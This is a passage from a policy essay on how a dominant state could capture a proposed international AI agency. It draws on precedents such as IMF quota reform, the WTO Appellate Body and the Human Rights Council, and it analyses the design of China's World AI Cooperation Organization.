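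Outside money could bring dependence. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) criticises the UN panel's proposal for a Global AI Fund. McNeil argues that if the fund relies on donated computing time, models and training from the dominant firms, poor countries may get more AI while the same firms keep control of it. The G77 raised a similar objection to tied money at the IAEA. The objection is stronger for AI, because a country can keep a donated radiotherapy machine, but a company can switch off a donated cloud account. Open-weight models would reduce this risk.

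### Developing states that want an agency

Kenya and South Africa signed the September appeal despite these complaints, probably because of their own experience with testing and inspection. South Africa has seen how inspectors can help a weaker state. After it gave up its bombs, IAEA teams spent two years checking its records and sites, and their findings helped convince other governments that it had disarmed. Kenya already takes part in the kind of testing an agency would do, as the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in 2024. Kazakhstan also signed, after three decades without a regional group in Vienna.

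By joining the founding talks, such states could influence terms that would be very hard to change later. The IAEA has distinguished between reserved and elected seats since 1957, and the 1999 reform still needs 50 more acceptances. Developing countries would gain from a clause that redistributed an AI agency's seats every ten years by a published formula unless two-thirds of the members voted to keep the old distribution. Governments that like the IAEA's existing Board can keep it by doing nothing, but under this clause they would have to win a vote.

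## Hearing China's case against US-dominated institutions

China usually negotiates alongside the G77 and shares its complaint that poorer countries have too few seats and votes. But it pays a fifth of the UN's regular budget, can veto Security Council resolutions and has founded several international organisations of its own. So although Chinese officials criticise American dominance, China might itself be the strongest member of an AI agency.

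### What Chinese officials object to

China's State Council Information Office gives the fullest official version of the argument in its white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (June 2026). The paper argues that a few rich countries built the post-war order with themselves at the "core" and everyone else at the "periphery", and that the rules still favour them. The office does not blame the UN Charter, which China was the first country to sign, but wants strong states to obey it. It complains more about the IMF and the World Bank.

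At Bretton Woods in 1944, delegates gave China 6.25% of the planned IMF quotas, the fourth-largest share, because President Roosevelt wanted to treat it as a great power. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government held the seat and kept it after fleeing to Taiwan. China's quota did not change while the total grew more than fourfold, so its share was under 2% when the People's Republic took over the seat in 1980.

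China also complains that votes lag behind economic weight. The white paper puts the Global South's share of the world economy at over 60%, measured by purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, the share is nearer 40%. The IMF's quota formula uses both measures but gives market rates more weight, so part of this dispute is about how to measure an economy.

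Chinese officials also accuse "some countries" of stretching the idea of national security to hold back other countries' technology. They are mainly objecting to US controls on advanced chip exports, which began in October 2022.

Finally, they object to small groups that write rules and expect everyone to follow them, which the white paper calls "exclusive governing clubs". In AI, the obvious examples are the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers and the international network of AI safety institutes, which began without China. *From solo to symphony* (2026), a commentary in the state magazine China Today, describes existing AI governance as "developed-country-centric". But Western governments did invite China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and China signed the declaration there.

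### The IMF reform that waited for Congress

China's strongest evidence is a reform that the IMF's governors approved in December 2010. It would double the fund's quotas, move more than 6% of quota shares to under-represented members and fast-growing economies, and reduce the number of European directors. Even the US Congress's own researchers accepted the reason for it, listing as a major concern that poorer economies' representation did not match their contribution to the world economy (Congressional Research Service, *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*, 2015).

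The package included an amendment to the fund's articles. The IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016) confirms that the amendment needed 85% of the total voting power. The United States could therefore block it alone.

The Obama administration had negotiated the reform and asked Congress to approve it, but the IMF's target date of October 2012 passed without a vote. In March 2014 the Senate dropped the reform from a bill on aid to Ukraine to get the bill past House Republicans. Some opponents objected to the cost, while others wanted the IMF to scrap an exemption, created for Greece in 2010, that let it make very large loans to countries that might be unable to repay their debts.

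Congress finally approved the reform on 18 December 2015, as part of a spending bill. Montanino (2015), in *Here's Why Congress' Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important*, attributed the delay to the American veto. China's central bank welcomed the vote "after protracted delay" (People's Bank of China, *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress*). The reform took effect on 26 January 2016 and raised China's quota from 3.996% to 6.394%, moving it from sixth-largest shareholder to third (Chen, 2015, *IMF reform 'set to raise renminbi's global profile'*). The new quota was barely larger than China's share in 1944, though by 2015 China produced about 15% of world output at market exchange rates.

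The white paper claims that "some countries" obstructed such reforms to maintain their hegemony. That motive is doubtful in this case. The reform cut the American share of the vote only from about 16.7% to 16.5%, which left the veto intact, and European countries gave up more. The president supported it, and his opponents in Congress were mostly arguing about money and Greece. But whatever the motive, one country's legislature made China wait three years for a change that most other members had already accepted.

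In return, Congress also asked for and got an end to the Greek exemption, which the IMF's Executive Board abolished in January 2016, days before the reform took effect. The fund's staff had proposed abolishing it in 2014, so Congress may only have hastened the decision. Still, a state can use its veto over changes to the IMF's constitution to influence lending policy in this way.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put the reform's net shift from advanced to emerging and developing economies at only 2.8%, because much of the rest moved between countries within each group. The IMF's articles require a review of quotas at least every five years but don't require any change. The review that ended in 2020 produced no increase, and the increase that governors approved in 2023 would raise every member's quota in proportion, leaving the shares unchanged. A promise to review an AI agency's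 votes would therefore give rising countries little protection unless the charter also changed the votes when members failed to agree.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Xi Jinping proposed the bank in October 2013, when the IMF reform was already a year late. Twenty-one Asian governments, including China's, signed a memorandum a year later. In March 2015 Britain applied to join despite American objections, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank's articles took effect on 25 December 2015, a week after Congress approved the IMF reform, and the bank opened the next month with 57 founding members. Neither the United States nor Japan joined.

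Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in 2015 that Congress was partly to blame for the new bank. Congress's delay was probably one cause among several. The bank finances roads and power stations, so it competes with the World Bank and with the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States each have more than twice China's votes. China also had large reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work. The closer substitute for the IMF is a reserve pool that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to create in 2014, and its members can draw only 30% of their allowance without an IMF programme.

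The bank also shows how China behaves when it is the strongest member. In 2015 a Chinese vice-minister of finance said that China was not seeking a veto and that its voting share would shrink as others joined. Membership has nearly doubled since then, but China's share is still above the 25% it needs to block major decisions. In June 2023 the bank's Canadian head of communications, Bob Pickard, resigned and claimed that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied this, and its internal review found no evidence for it. Canada froze its dealings with the bank, and an internal review was unlikely to satisfy it.

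Some evidence also counts against Pickard's view. The bank suspended its business in Russia and Belarus in March 2022, a month after Xi and Vladimir Putin had declared a friendship with "no limits". The Indian Express judged that China had had limited success in using such institutions to break the dominance of the IMF and the World Bank. If the new bank's independence leaves China with only modest influence, that is a reasonable trade-off for the other members.

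### The argument moves to AI

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), argued that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposed "exclusive groups", "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures". Xi announced the initiative a day after the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips, according to International Business Times. Officials almost certainly drafted it before then, but the first controls were already a year old, and the passage on supply chains is plainly about them. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* noted that China had borrowed British and American language on testing while protecting its own access to AI and its sovereignty.

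The ministry also supported UN discussions on founding an international institution to govern AI, nearly three years before Finland and Norway launched their appeal. It wanted AI governance to be based on consensus. If an agency made decisions by consensus, the United States could not steer it by outvoting China, but either country could block any decision.

The ministry became more specific in July 2025. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) treats the UN as the main channel, gives a role in standards to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, and proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results, so none has to admit foreign testers. Each government was accusing the other of trying to write the world's rules, and three days earlier the White House had published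 its own AI plan, in which it told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including the ITU.

The *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in September 2025, describes AI as one of several fields that lack rules. It lists three failings of existing institutions: they under-represent the Global South, powerful states ignore their decisions, and they achieve too little. Its first principle of reform is sovereign equality, including freedom from outside interference in domestic affairs.

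Xi brought these themes together in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after China and its partners formally established the World AI Cooperation Organization. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned against "creating new historical injustice". He asked other governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point at the same event, warning that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology.

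The complaint about security also has support outside China. The Indian Express warned that legitimate safety concerns might become a "cloak" for denying technology to other countries, and cited the US order of June 2026 that barred all foreigners from using two Anthropic models. India is not an ally of China, so this is better evidence of the argument's appeal than praise from governments that want Chinese loans.

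The United States answers that the most advanced chips can train military systems, which is true. China also restricts trade on security grounds. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them a month later under a deal with Washington. A rule against "overstretching" national security would have little effect unless someone other than the state restricting trade could decide when security was a pretext.

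Chinese experts tend to argue that the controls don't work. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) claims that they have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. For the second point, it cites an American commentary on a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration had abandoned by the time the report appeared. The claim may still hold for other controls, but the report doesn't show this.

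### Fear of capture, or dislike of inspectors?

A government might oppose an AI agency because a rival would run it, or because it doesn't want foreigners inside its data centres at all. A fairer board would address only the first worry, which is the one the Chinese texts mostly express.

| Text | On control by a few states | On checking AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies | Wants testing by level of risk; no mention of international inspectors |
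| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Wants the UN as main channel | Wants risk testing and mutual recognition; no mention of inspectors |
| Concept Paper, 2025 | Wants more say for the Global South; opposes unilateral sanctions | Nothing specific; stresses non-interference |
| World Internet Conference report, 2025 | Criticises export controls | Praises the IAEA's "rigorous inspections" as a source of lessons for AI |
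| White paper, 2026 | Opposes "exclusive governing clubs" | Wants AI governance to guard a "red line" of security; no mention of AI inspectors |
| Xi's speech, 2026 | Opposes a "solo performance" by one country | Wants monitoring and early warning; no mention of inspectors |

China's silence on inspectors could mean it would accept them on the right terms, or that it assumes nobody will send any. Its emphasis on sovereignty, consensus and mutual recognition suggests it would rather do its own testing.

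The one text favourable to inspections comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with state backing, and is not a government document. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and staff of Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state institutes contributed. They recommend a framework centred on the UN. Other Chinese scientists have gone further. In 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western colleagues in asking governments to develop ways of verifying each other's claims about AI safety. Neither group can make commitments on behalf of the Chinese government.

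China's conduct in earlier negotiations is a better guide. In the 1996 talks on a treaty to ban nuclear tests, China accepted inspections in principle but did not want intelligence from American satellites and spies to trigger them. It also wanted each inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council. The United States wanted approval to be easier. They settled on 30 votes out of 51, and agreed that members could use their own intelligence if they had gathered it lawfully. China signed, though neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty and it has never entered into force. China's fear of capture was specifically about third-party information, and the negotiators found terms that eased it.

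China has also hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of them routine visits that follow set rules. It was much less cooperative when inspectors suspected a problem. In early 2021 a team convened by the WHO spent four weeks in China looking for the origin of Covid-19, and some of its members complained that they had not received the raw data on the first patients. That July the WHO proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, rejected the plan, saying it showed arrogance towards science.

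American control of the WHO can't easily explain that refusal. Donald Trump had tried to leave the organisation the year before because he thought it favoured China. But Washington was pressing for the same laboratories to open, and Chinese officials treated the proposal as part of that campaign. Judging by this record, China would probably accept routine checks of declared data centres but resist a sudden visit prompted by an American tip, regardless of who sat on the agency's board.

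### China's influence inside existing bodies

The most common reply to China is that it already has great power in the institutions it criticises. It has held a Security Council veto since 1971 and has used it to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. In January 1997 it vetoed a peacekeeping mission of 155 military observers to Guatemala, whose government supported Taiwan's campaign for a UN seat. Ten days later, after Guatemala gave assurances about Taiwan, China let the mission go ahead.

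China's influence has grown since then. According to the white paper, its share of the UN's regular budget rose from less than 1% in 2000 to over 20% in 2025, the number of Chinese staff has grown steadily, and China has served six terms on the Human Rights Council. In 2020 Chinese citizens headed four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, more than any other nationality. The white paper presents the payments, the staff and the council terms as the conduct of a responsible major country, while American officials see them as a takeover.

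The ITU is the case most relevant to AI, since China wants it to help set AI standards. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, led it from 2015 to 2022. In 2019 he defended the Chinese company Huawei, saying the United States had produced no evidence that the company's equipment was a security risk. Later that year Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed a new design for the internet, which critics thought would make it easier for governments to control what people did online. The Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were also drafting the ITU's standards for facial recognition, which many developing countries adopt as policy.

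Members are supposed to propose standards, and other companies could have put more of their own people into the working groups. The new internet design met strong opposition, and the ITU did not adopt it. In 2022 the members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, by 139 votes to 25 to succeed Zhao. The other members were able to limit whatever influence China had gained, so the ITU is an example of influence rather than capture.

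The accusation is stronger at the Human Rights Council. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Michelle Bachelet, the human rights chief, had said that about 40 governments had asked her in writing not to publish the report. She released it minutes before her term ended. In October, Western members asked the council only to debate the report, and lost 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions. China had lobbied hard, and its ambassador, Chen Xu, told members that China was the target that day and any other developing country might be next.

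Beijing called the report disinformation and the motion interference in its domestic affairs. Many of the governments that voted with China had their own reasons to do so, since they also dislike scrutiny of their records. The vote shows that China could assemble a blocking majority, but not that it bought one. It also shows a problem with China's demand for more weight for developing countries. They might use that weight to protect one another from investigation, and an AI agency that faithfully reflected their wishes could still fail in its mandate.

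Chinese officials answer the general charge by saying they want to improve the existing order. The foreign ministry's concept paper denies any plan to overturn it or build another outside it. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank critical of Beijing, argues that this inclusive language obscures the building of parallel institutions under Chinese leadership. The white paper lists several, including a mediation body in Hong Kong and a data organisation in Beijing. An institution outside the UN doesn't have to undermine it, and Western governments have founded many. But China can't consistently condemn small clubs while expecting the rules of its own clubs to become universal. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes a government balancing global ambitions against financial restraint, which makes it less likely that China would fund a large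 AI agency by itself.

Emma Reilly, a lawyer in the UN's human rights office, reported that colleagues were giving the Chinese delegation the names of activists who planned to attend the Human Rights Council. The office acknowledged in 2017 that Chinese and other diplomats regularly asked about particular people, and that it had confirmed some names once it was sure there was no obvious security risk. The UN later said the practice had stopped in 2015. Reilly says it continued, and the UN dismissed her in 2021. An AI agency would hold the names of engineers who had reported their employers, and its charter should forbid staff to confirm those names to any government.

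## Deciding how much privilege to accept to keep the strongest state in

Equal treatment, which China and the G77 both demand, may be what keeps the strongest AI state out of an agency. Founders who want that state as a member then face a dilemma:

1. An agency without the strongest AI state cannot govern the most advanced AI.
2. That state will join only if it gets privileges.
3. Privileges make capture possible.
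4. So any agency that can govern the most advanced AI is open to capture.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

### What a body can do without the strongest state

The organisation in Vienna that monitors the nuclear test ban has worked for three decades without American ratification. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and it can't take effect until nine more named states ratify it. The organisation's staff still run about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But nobody can order an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. When the head of American military intelligence said in 2019 that Russia was probably not keeping to a complete ban, the organisation could not send inspectors to check. The example is also imperfect, because the United States has signed the treaty, hosts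 some of the stations and has usually paid more than a fifth of the budget.

The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court, which has convicted Congolese militia leaders and in March 2025 took custody of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines. The court depends on governments to make arrests. Mongolia, a member state, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, although the court had wanted him since 2023. The United States has since disrupted the court's daily work through sanctions, despite being outside it.

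An AI agency would have a harder job than the test-ban monitors, because a training run produces no seismic signal that other countries can detect. Without the United States, it could still test any model that a company wanted to sell in member countries, and companies do accept rules to keep access to large markets. Most of the major ones have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Chatham House, although the code is voluntary and few governments elsewhere have copied the EU's approach. A company could respond to a stricter regime by using its best model only internally, out of the agency's reach.

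### Strong states under equal rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows that a strong state will sometimes accept rules that treat it like everyone else. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The United States, which had pushed for a firmer system, gave up that right along with the other members. *The Crisis in Geneva* (Kucik, 2020) counted 154 complaints against the United States and 124 that it had brought itself. The United States lost 89% of the cases against it that reached a ruling, close to the average of 92% for all members, which is high because governments mostly sue when they expect to win.

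Some of those defeats changed American policy. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The WTO ruled against them, and he dropped them in December 2003, more than a year ahead of schedule. The National Foreign Trade Council, in *NFTC Lauds Administration’s Decision to Eliminate Steel Tariffs in Question by WTO* (2003), praised him for complying. Lori Wallach of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the WTO, wrote in *U.S. to Comply with WTO Order* (2003) that people could now stop claiming the WTO had no power. The European Union had also threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. In AI, the only members with comparable leverage over the United States would be China and perhaps the Netherlands, which makes machines that every advanced chipmaker needs.

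American compliance was patchy even before the system broke down. Grimmett (2012), in *WTO Dispute Settlement*, found that the United States had complied in many cases but that 14 were still open. One of them, about Japanese steel, dates from 2001. The United States filed its 269th update on it in April 2026, in which the administration said it would confer with Congress (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). Kucik reports that American compliance fell from 65% to 46% after a 2008 ruling in which the WTO's judges insisted on following precedent. His data stop at 2011, so the lower figure covers only about three years of cases, which the government had had less time to act on.

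The United States eventually disabled the appeals court, the Appellate Body. Members appoint its judges by consensus, so any member can block an appointment. According to *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021), the Obama administration blocked individual judges, and the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment as judges' terms ran out. From 11 December 2019, the court no longer had the three judges it needs to hear a case. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. A government that loses before the lower panel can now appeal to a court with no judges, which stops the ruling from taking effect and the winner from retaliating.

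Washington complains that the judges invented obligations. It told members in April that limits on the judges' powers protect American sovereignty by keeping the country from being bound by rules that Congress has not approved. The complaint has some substance. WTO rulings do not formally bind later judges, yet Kucik found that the Appellate Body followed its earlier decisions in 76% of its citations and extended them to new issues in another 10%. Other governments shared some of the American concerns but did not want to close the court. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

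In February, the United States itself lost a case about clean-energy tax credits and appealed to the court it was keeping empty (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). It had accepted equal rules for 24 years, then escaped them by using every member's right to block appointments. So even if the strongest state asks for no privilege when it joins an AI agency, the founders should look for clauses that could later give it one. If the agency's members appoint its review panel by consensus, the charter should let them vote when they fail to agree within, say, six months, and keep the current panelists in office until their successors are appointed.

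Other governments have built a substitute court without the United States. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports that its 62 members, including China, the European Union, Japan and Britain, account for 60.4% of world trade. They have agreed to accept the decisions of arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, says it is a myth that the wider system has stopped working, and WTO members have brought 55 new cases since the original court closed, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). But a WTO legal director counted 25 appeals to the empty court, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), and the substitute can't help anyone who wins a case against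 the United States, because the United States hasn't joined it.

Privileges do not always bring the strongest state in. In 1994 negotiators rewrote the seabed mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to meet American objections, and reserved a seat on the seabed authority's council for the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect. The United States has still not ratified the convention, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for seabed mining in international waters. Chatham House expects similar reluctance over AI, because Washington can regulate its own companies and Beijing cannot accept outsiders' access to model weights and training. Any privilege that founders offer to bring the strongest state in should lapse unless that state ratifies by a fixed date.

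Strong states can also create exceptions for themselves through domestic law. The United States accepted the same inspections as other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate forbade sending samples to laboratories abroad. An assessor should therefore read the ratifying laws as well as the charter.

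### The resolution the Security Council did not pass

The United States has a veto in the Security Council, but this did not get it the resolution it wanted on Iraq. In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance to disarm. The following February, the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had failed to take it. Of the other members, only Bulgaria openly supported them. France threatened a veto, and six members, including Angola, Chile and Pakistan, remained undecided. The sponsors withdrew the draft on 17 March 2003 without a vote, and the invasion began three days later. Washington and London argued that earlier resolutions authorised it.

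In the aid studies, the United States seems able to buy the votes of governments like those of the undecided members. On this question they held out, perhaps because public opinion in their countries was strongly against the war. After failing to steer the Council, the United States bypassed it.

Bypassing the UN Security Council was expensive for the United States. In 1991, when the Council had authorised force against Iraq, allies paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. In 2003, without that authorisation, the United States paid for most of the war itself. The Council's other members then partly accommodated the United States. In May 2003 the Council lifted sanctions on Iraq and recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, with no votes against.

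Founders should resist most strongly any privilege that would let a state direct the agency, such as a reserved post in charge of inspections or the sole right to draft proposals. Refusing every privilege would not protect the agency from capture, because much of the strongest state's influence comes from its ability to act without the agency, as in Stone's model. If an AI agency resisted American pressure to condemn a Chinese data centre, it might keep its integrity, but the United States might then act alone against the site.

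### Gruber's reluctant members and Ikenberry's restrained hegemon

Weaker states may have little choice about the terms they accept. Lloyd Gruber, a political scientist, argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that governments sometimes join bodies they would have preferred never to exist. If powerful states can go ahead without the others, the others can no longer keep the status quo and must choose between joining and being left out. One of his cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once the United States and Canada had a free trade deal, Mexico could no longer trade with the United States on the same terms as Canada without a deal of its own.

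Suppose a middle power's position is worth 100 points before any AI agency exists. The strongest state and its allies then create one whose members get preferential access to advanced chips. The middle power would have 90 points inside the agency, because it must accept lopsided inspections, and 75 outside. It joins, and its consent is real, but it is ten points worse off than before. A long list of members therefore does not show that an agency serves them. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Richard Rosecrance applauded Gruber's insight into why states join but disagreed with his explanation for the growth of institutions.

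Ikenberry, in *Liberal Leviathan*, cites Gruber's argument and then makes a case that strong states have to bind themselves too. They would like rules for everyone else and freedom for themselves, but forcing others to comply is costly and makes the resulting order look illegitimate. A strong state can get willing cooperation more cheaply by giving up some of its own freedom. In his account, the bargain depends on four things:

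- how badly the strong state could hurt or abandon the weaker ones;
- whether it can credibly restrain itself;
- how much it cares about fixing the weaker states' policies;
- whether those states can keep their commitments.

Ikenberry uses this to explain why the United States joined a multilateral alliance in Europe after 1945 but made separate deals in East Asia, where it wanted less from its partners and had more power over them. For the same reasoning to favor an AI agency, the United States would have to want something similar from other governments. It might want them to protect models from theft, report incidents or control chip exports. It already seeks some of this through bilateral deals and its Pax Silica partnership, so it has less reason to bind itself in an agency.

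Credible restraint is now the harder condition for the United States to meet. Ikenberry argued in 2001 that the United States was too enmeshed in institutions to free itself, and he admits that the Bush years strained this theory, because Bush tried to do so anyway. He now falls back on the claim that a president who tries will suffer for it, which the cost of the Iraq war supports. Trump's withdrawals from international organisations make an American promise of restraint less believable. Gruber seems the better guide to what the United States could demand today, and Ikenberry to why an agency built on those demands might not last.

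Middle powers could apply Gruber's argument to the United States. If enough of them founded an agency first and opened their markets only to companies that passed its tests, American companies would have to pass the tests or lose those markets, and might press Washington to join. The coalition's combined market would have to be too valuable for those companies to give up. The European Union probably couldn't do this alone, but with Japan, India and Britain it might.

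### Comparing the agency with what would exist without it

A fair agency may not be achievable, so a biased one should be compared with the other possible outcomes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted several overlapping bodies instead of one agency. Such bodies can start work without a treaty and choose different members for different tasks, but they leave gaps, and governments can use whichever forum suits them. The world might also divide into American and Chinese blocs that test only their own models, or one state might act alone against AI projects it considers dangerous.

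An assessor can compare these outcomes by estimating how many dangerous models testers would catch in each. In this invented example, companies train ten such models over a decade, six of them in the strongest state. A national testing body there catches two of the six. The biased agency never finds fault with the strongest state's models but thoroughly tests the rival state's models.

| Situation | Strongest state (6) | Rival (2) | Elsewhere (2) | Caught |
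|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agency | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rival blocs test their own models | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Biased agency, national testing continues | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Biased agency replaces national testing | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The biased agency does best as long as national testing continues. If the strongest state's government closes its own testing body because it considers the agency's certificate enough, testers catch no more than they would without the agency, and the six dangerous models look safe. An assessor should therefore ask which existing checks the agency would replace. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between weak and strong capture applies here, with the likely alternative to the agency as the baseline.

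The total also doesn't show who bears the burden. The rival faces every inspection while the strongest state faces none, so the rival may leave, and the agency would then catch fewer models than the table shows. Unilateral action, such as sabotage or an air strike, might also stop the rival's two models, but it would risk a war.

A government's answer also depends on when it has to decide. Before the founding, a group of middle powers can still refuse to sign and perhaps prevent a bad agency, so they should compare the proposed agency with having none. After it opens, a single latecomer can compare only membership with exclusion. Delay might improve the terms. Chatham House thinks durable rules may come only after a crisis, when the strongest state might want more help from others, though the crisis could also persuade that state to act alone.

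Privileges that founders accept under pressure should therefore expire. If the strongest state gets a right to postpone inspections at military sites, the charter could require it to announce each postponement. The charter could also end the right after ten years unless two-thirds of the members vote to renew it. The strongest state could threaten to leave when the vote came, but by then its companies might rely on the agency's certificates to sell abroad.

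## Judging four designs for an AI agency

Founders write their concessions to the strongest state into a charter or a proposal, where anyone can check them. Governments have signed one founding agreement so far, for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. OpenAI has proposed a network centred on an American government office. A Cambridge researcher has designed a treaty agency modelled on the IAEA, and an Oxford research group has drafted a consortium whose members vote in proportion to what they invest. An assessor can compare all four on votes, money, posts, headquarters location, information, and the decisions that the rules leave to judgement.

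### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO in 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon followed, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. By November there were 38 signatories, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia. Most are in Asia and Africa, and few apart from China have much of an AI industry. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed the September appeal for a new international institution, so they evidently don't think they have to choose between the two.

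Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Members are to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, align their rules and technical standards, and support open-source software. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting data centres or testing models, so WAICO will have no inspectors for China to use against a rival.

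WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council can decide only when two-thirds of the members attend. It tries for consensus first, and if that fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Each member appears to have one vote, so China's formal share of the vote shrinks with every state that ratifies.

| Members | China's share of votes | To pass, if all vote | To block, if all vote | To pass at the smallest legal meeting |
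|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 2 | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 29 | 3.4% | 20 | 10 | 14 of 20 |
| 38 | 2.6% | 26 | 13 | 18 of 26 |

If all 38 signatories ratify and vote, China will have the same voting power as Dominica. It will need 12 partners to block a proposal and 25 to pass one.

Magliveras says the fewest votes that can carry a decision among 29 members is 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so it takes 14. He also warns that a single vote could be enough while WAICO has only three members, but this could happen only if the other member at the meeting abstained.

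He is right to worry about the early months, though, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first state to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian website Klerk.ru. It isn't clear whether a third state has ratified, and so whether WAICO legally exists yet. When it does, China and Russia could have two of the three votes, which is exactly two-thirds. The Council adopts the financial regulations, sets the scale of dues and approves new members. It will probably also define the powers of its chair. States that ratify a year later will need a two-thirds majority to change these decisions.

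WAICO's dues will follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, with possible adjustments for a member's level of development. The Council has not yet set the scale. Suppose China pays 50 units, five other large economies pay 10 each, and the remaining 32 members pay one each. China would then pay 50 of 132 units, or 38% of the dues, but have less than 3% of the votes. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. As Magliveras describes it, the agreement sets no limit on these gifts, so a few large Chinese companies could become important donors.

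The Council elects its chair with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The head of the Secretariat would draft the papers and hire the staff, but Magliveras mentions no procedure for choosing that person. SESEC reports that WAICO is still settling its leadership. The nationality of the first head and deputies will be the earliest useful evidence of how China intends to use its position.

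The headquarters will stay in Shanghai, and the Chinese government also receives ratifications as the depositary. Delegates' visas, staff immunities and the protection of files will depend on a headquarters agreement with China. A second site would help. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host a Central Asian office, according to an AI-generated digest by Caixin Global.

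China probably has its strongest hold over the benefits that members joined to get. Besides 5,000 training places, Xi Jinping promised cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Because these are the Chinese government's own offers, it can choose the recipients without a Council vote, much as an earmarking donor does. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread "with infrastructure and model integration rather than through documents". In the same collection, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 thinks China doesn't need WAICO to replace other bodies, because members could learn China's approach there and then promote it elsewhere.

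How much a member depends on China varies with the kind of help it gets. A member could go on using Chinese open-weight models after a quarrel with Beijing, but a weather service that relies on Chinese engineers for updates would be in a weaker position.

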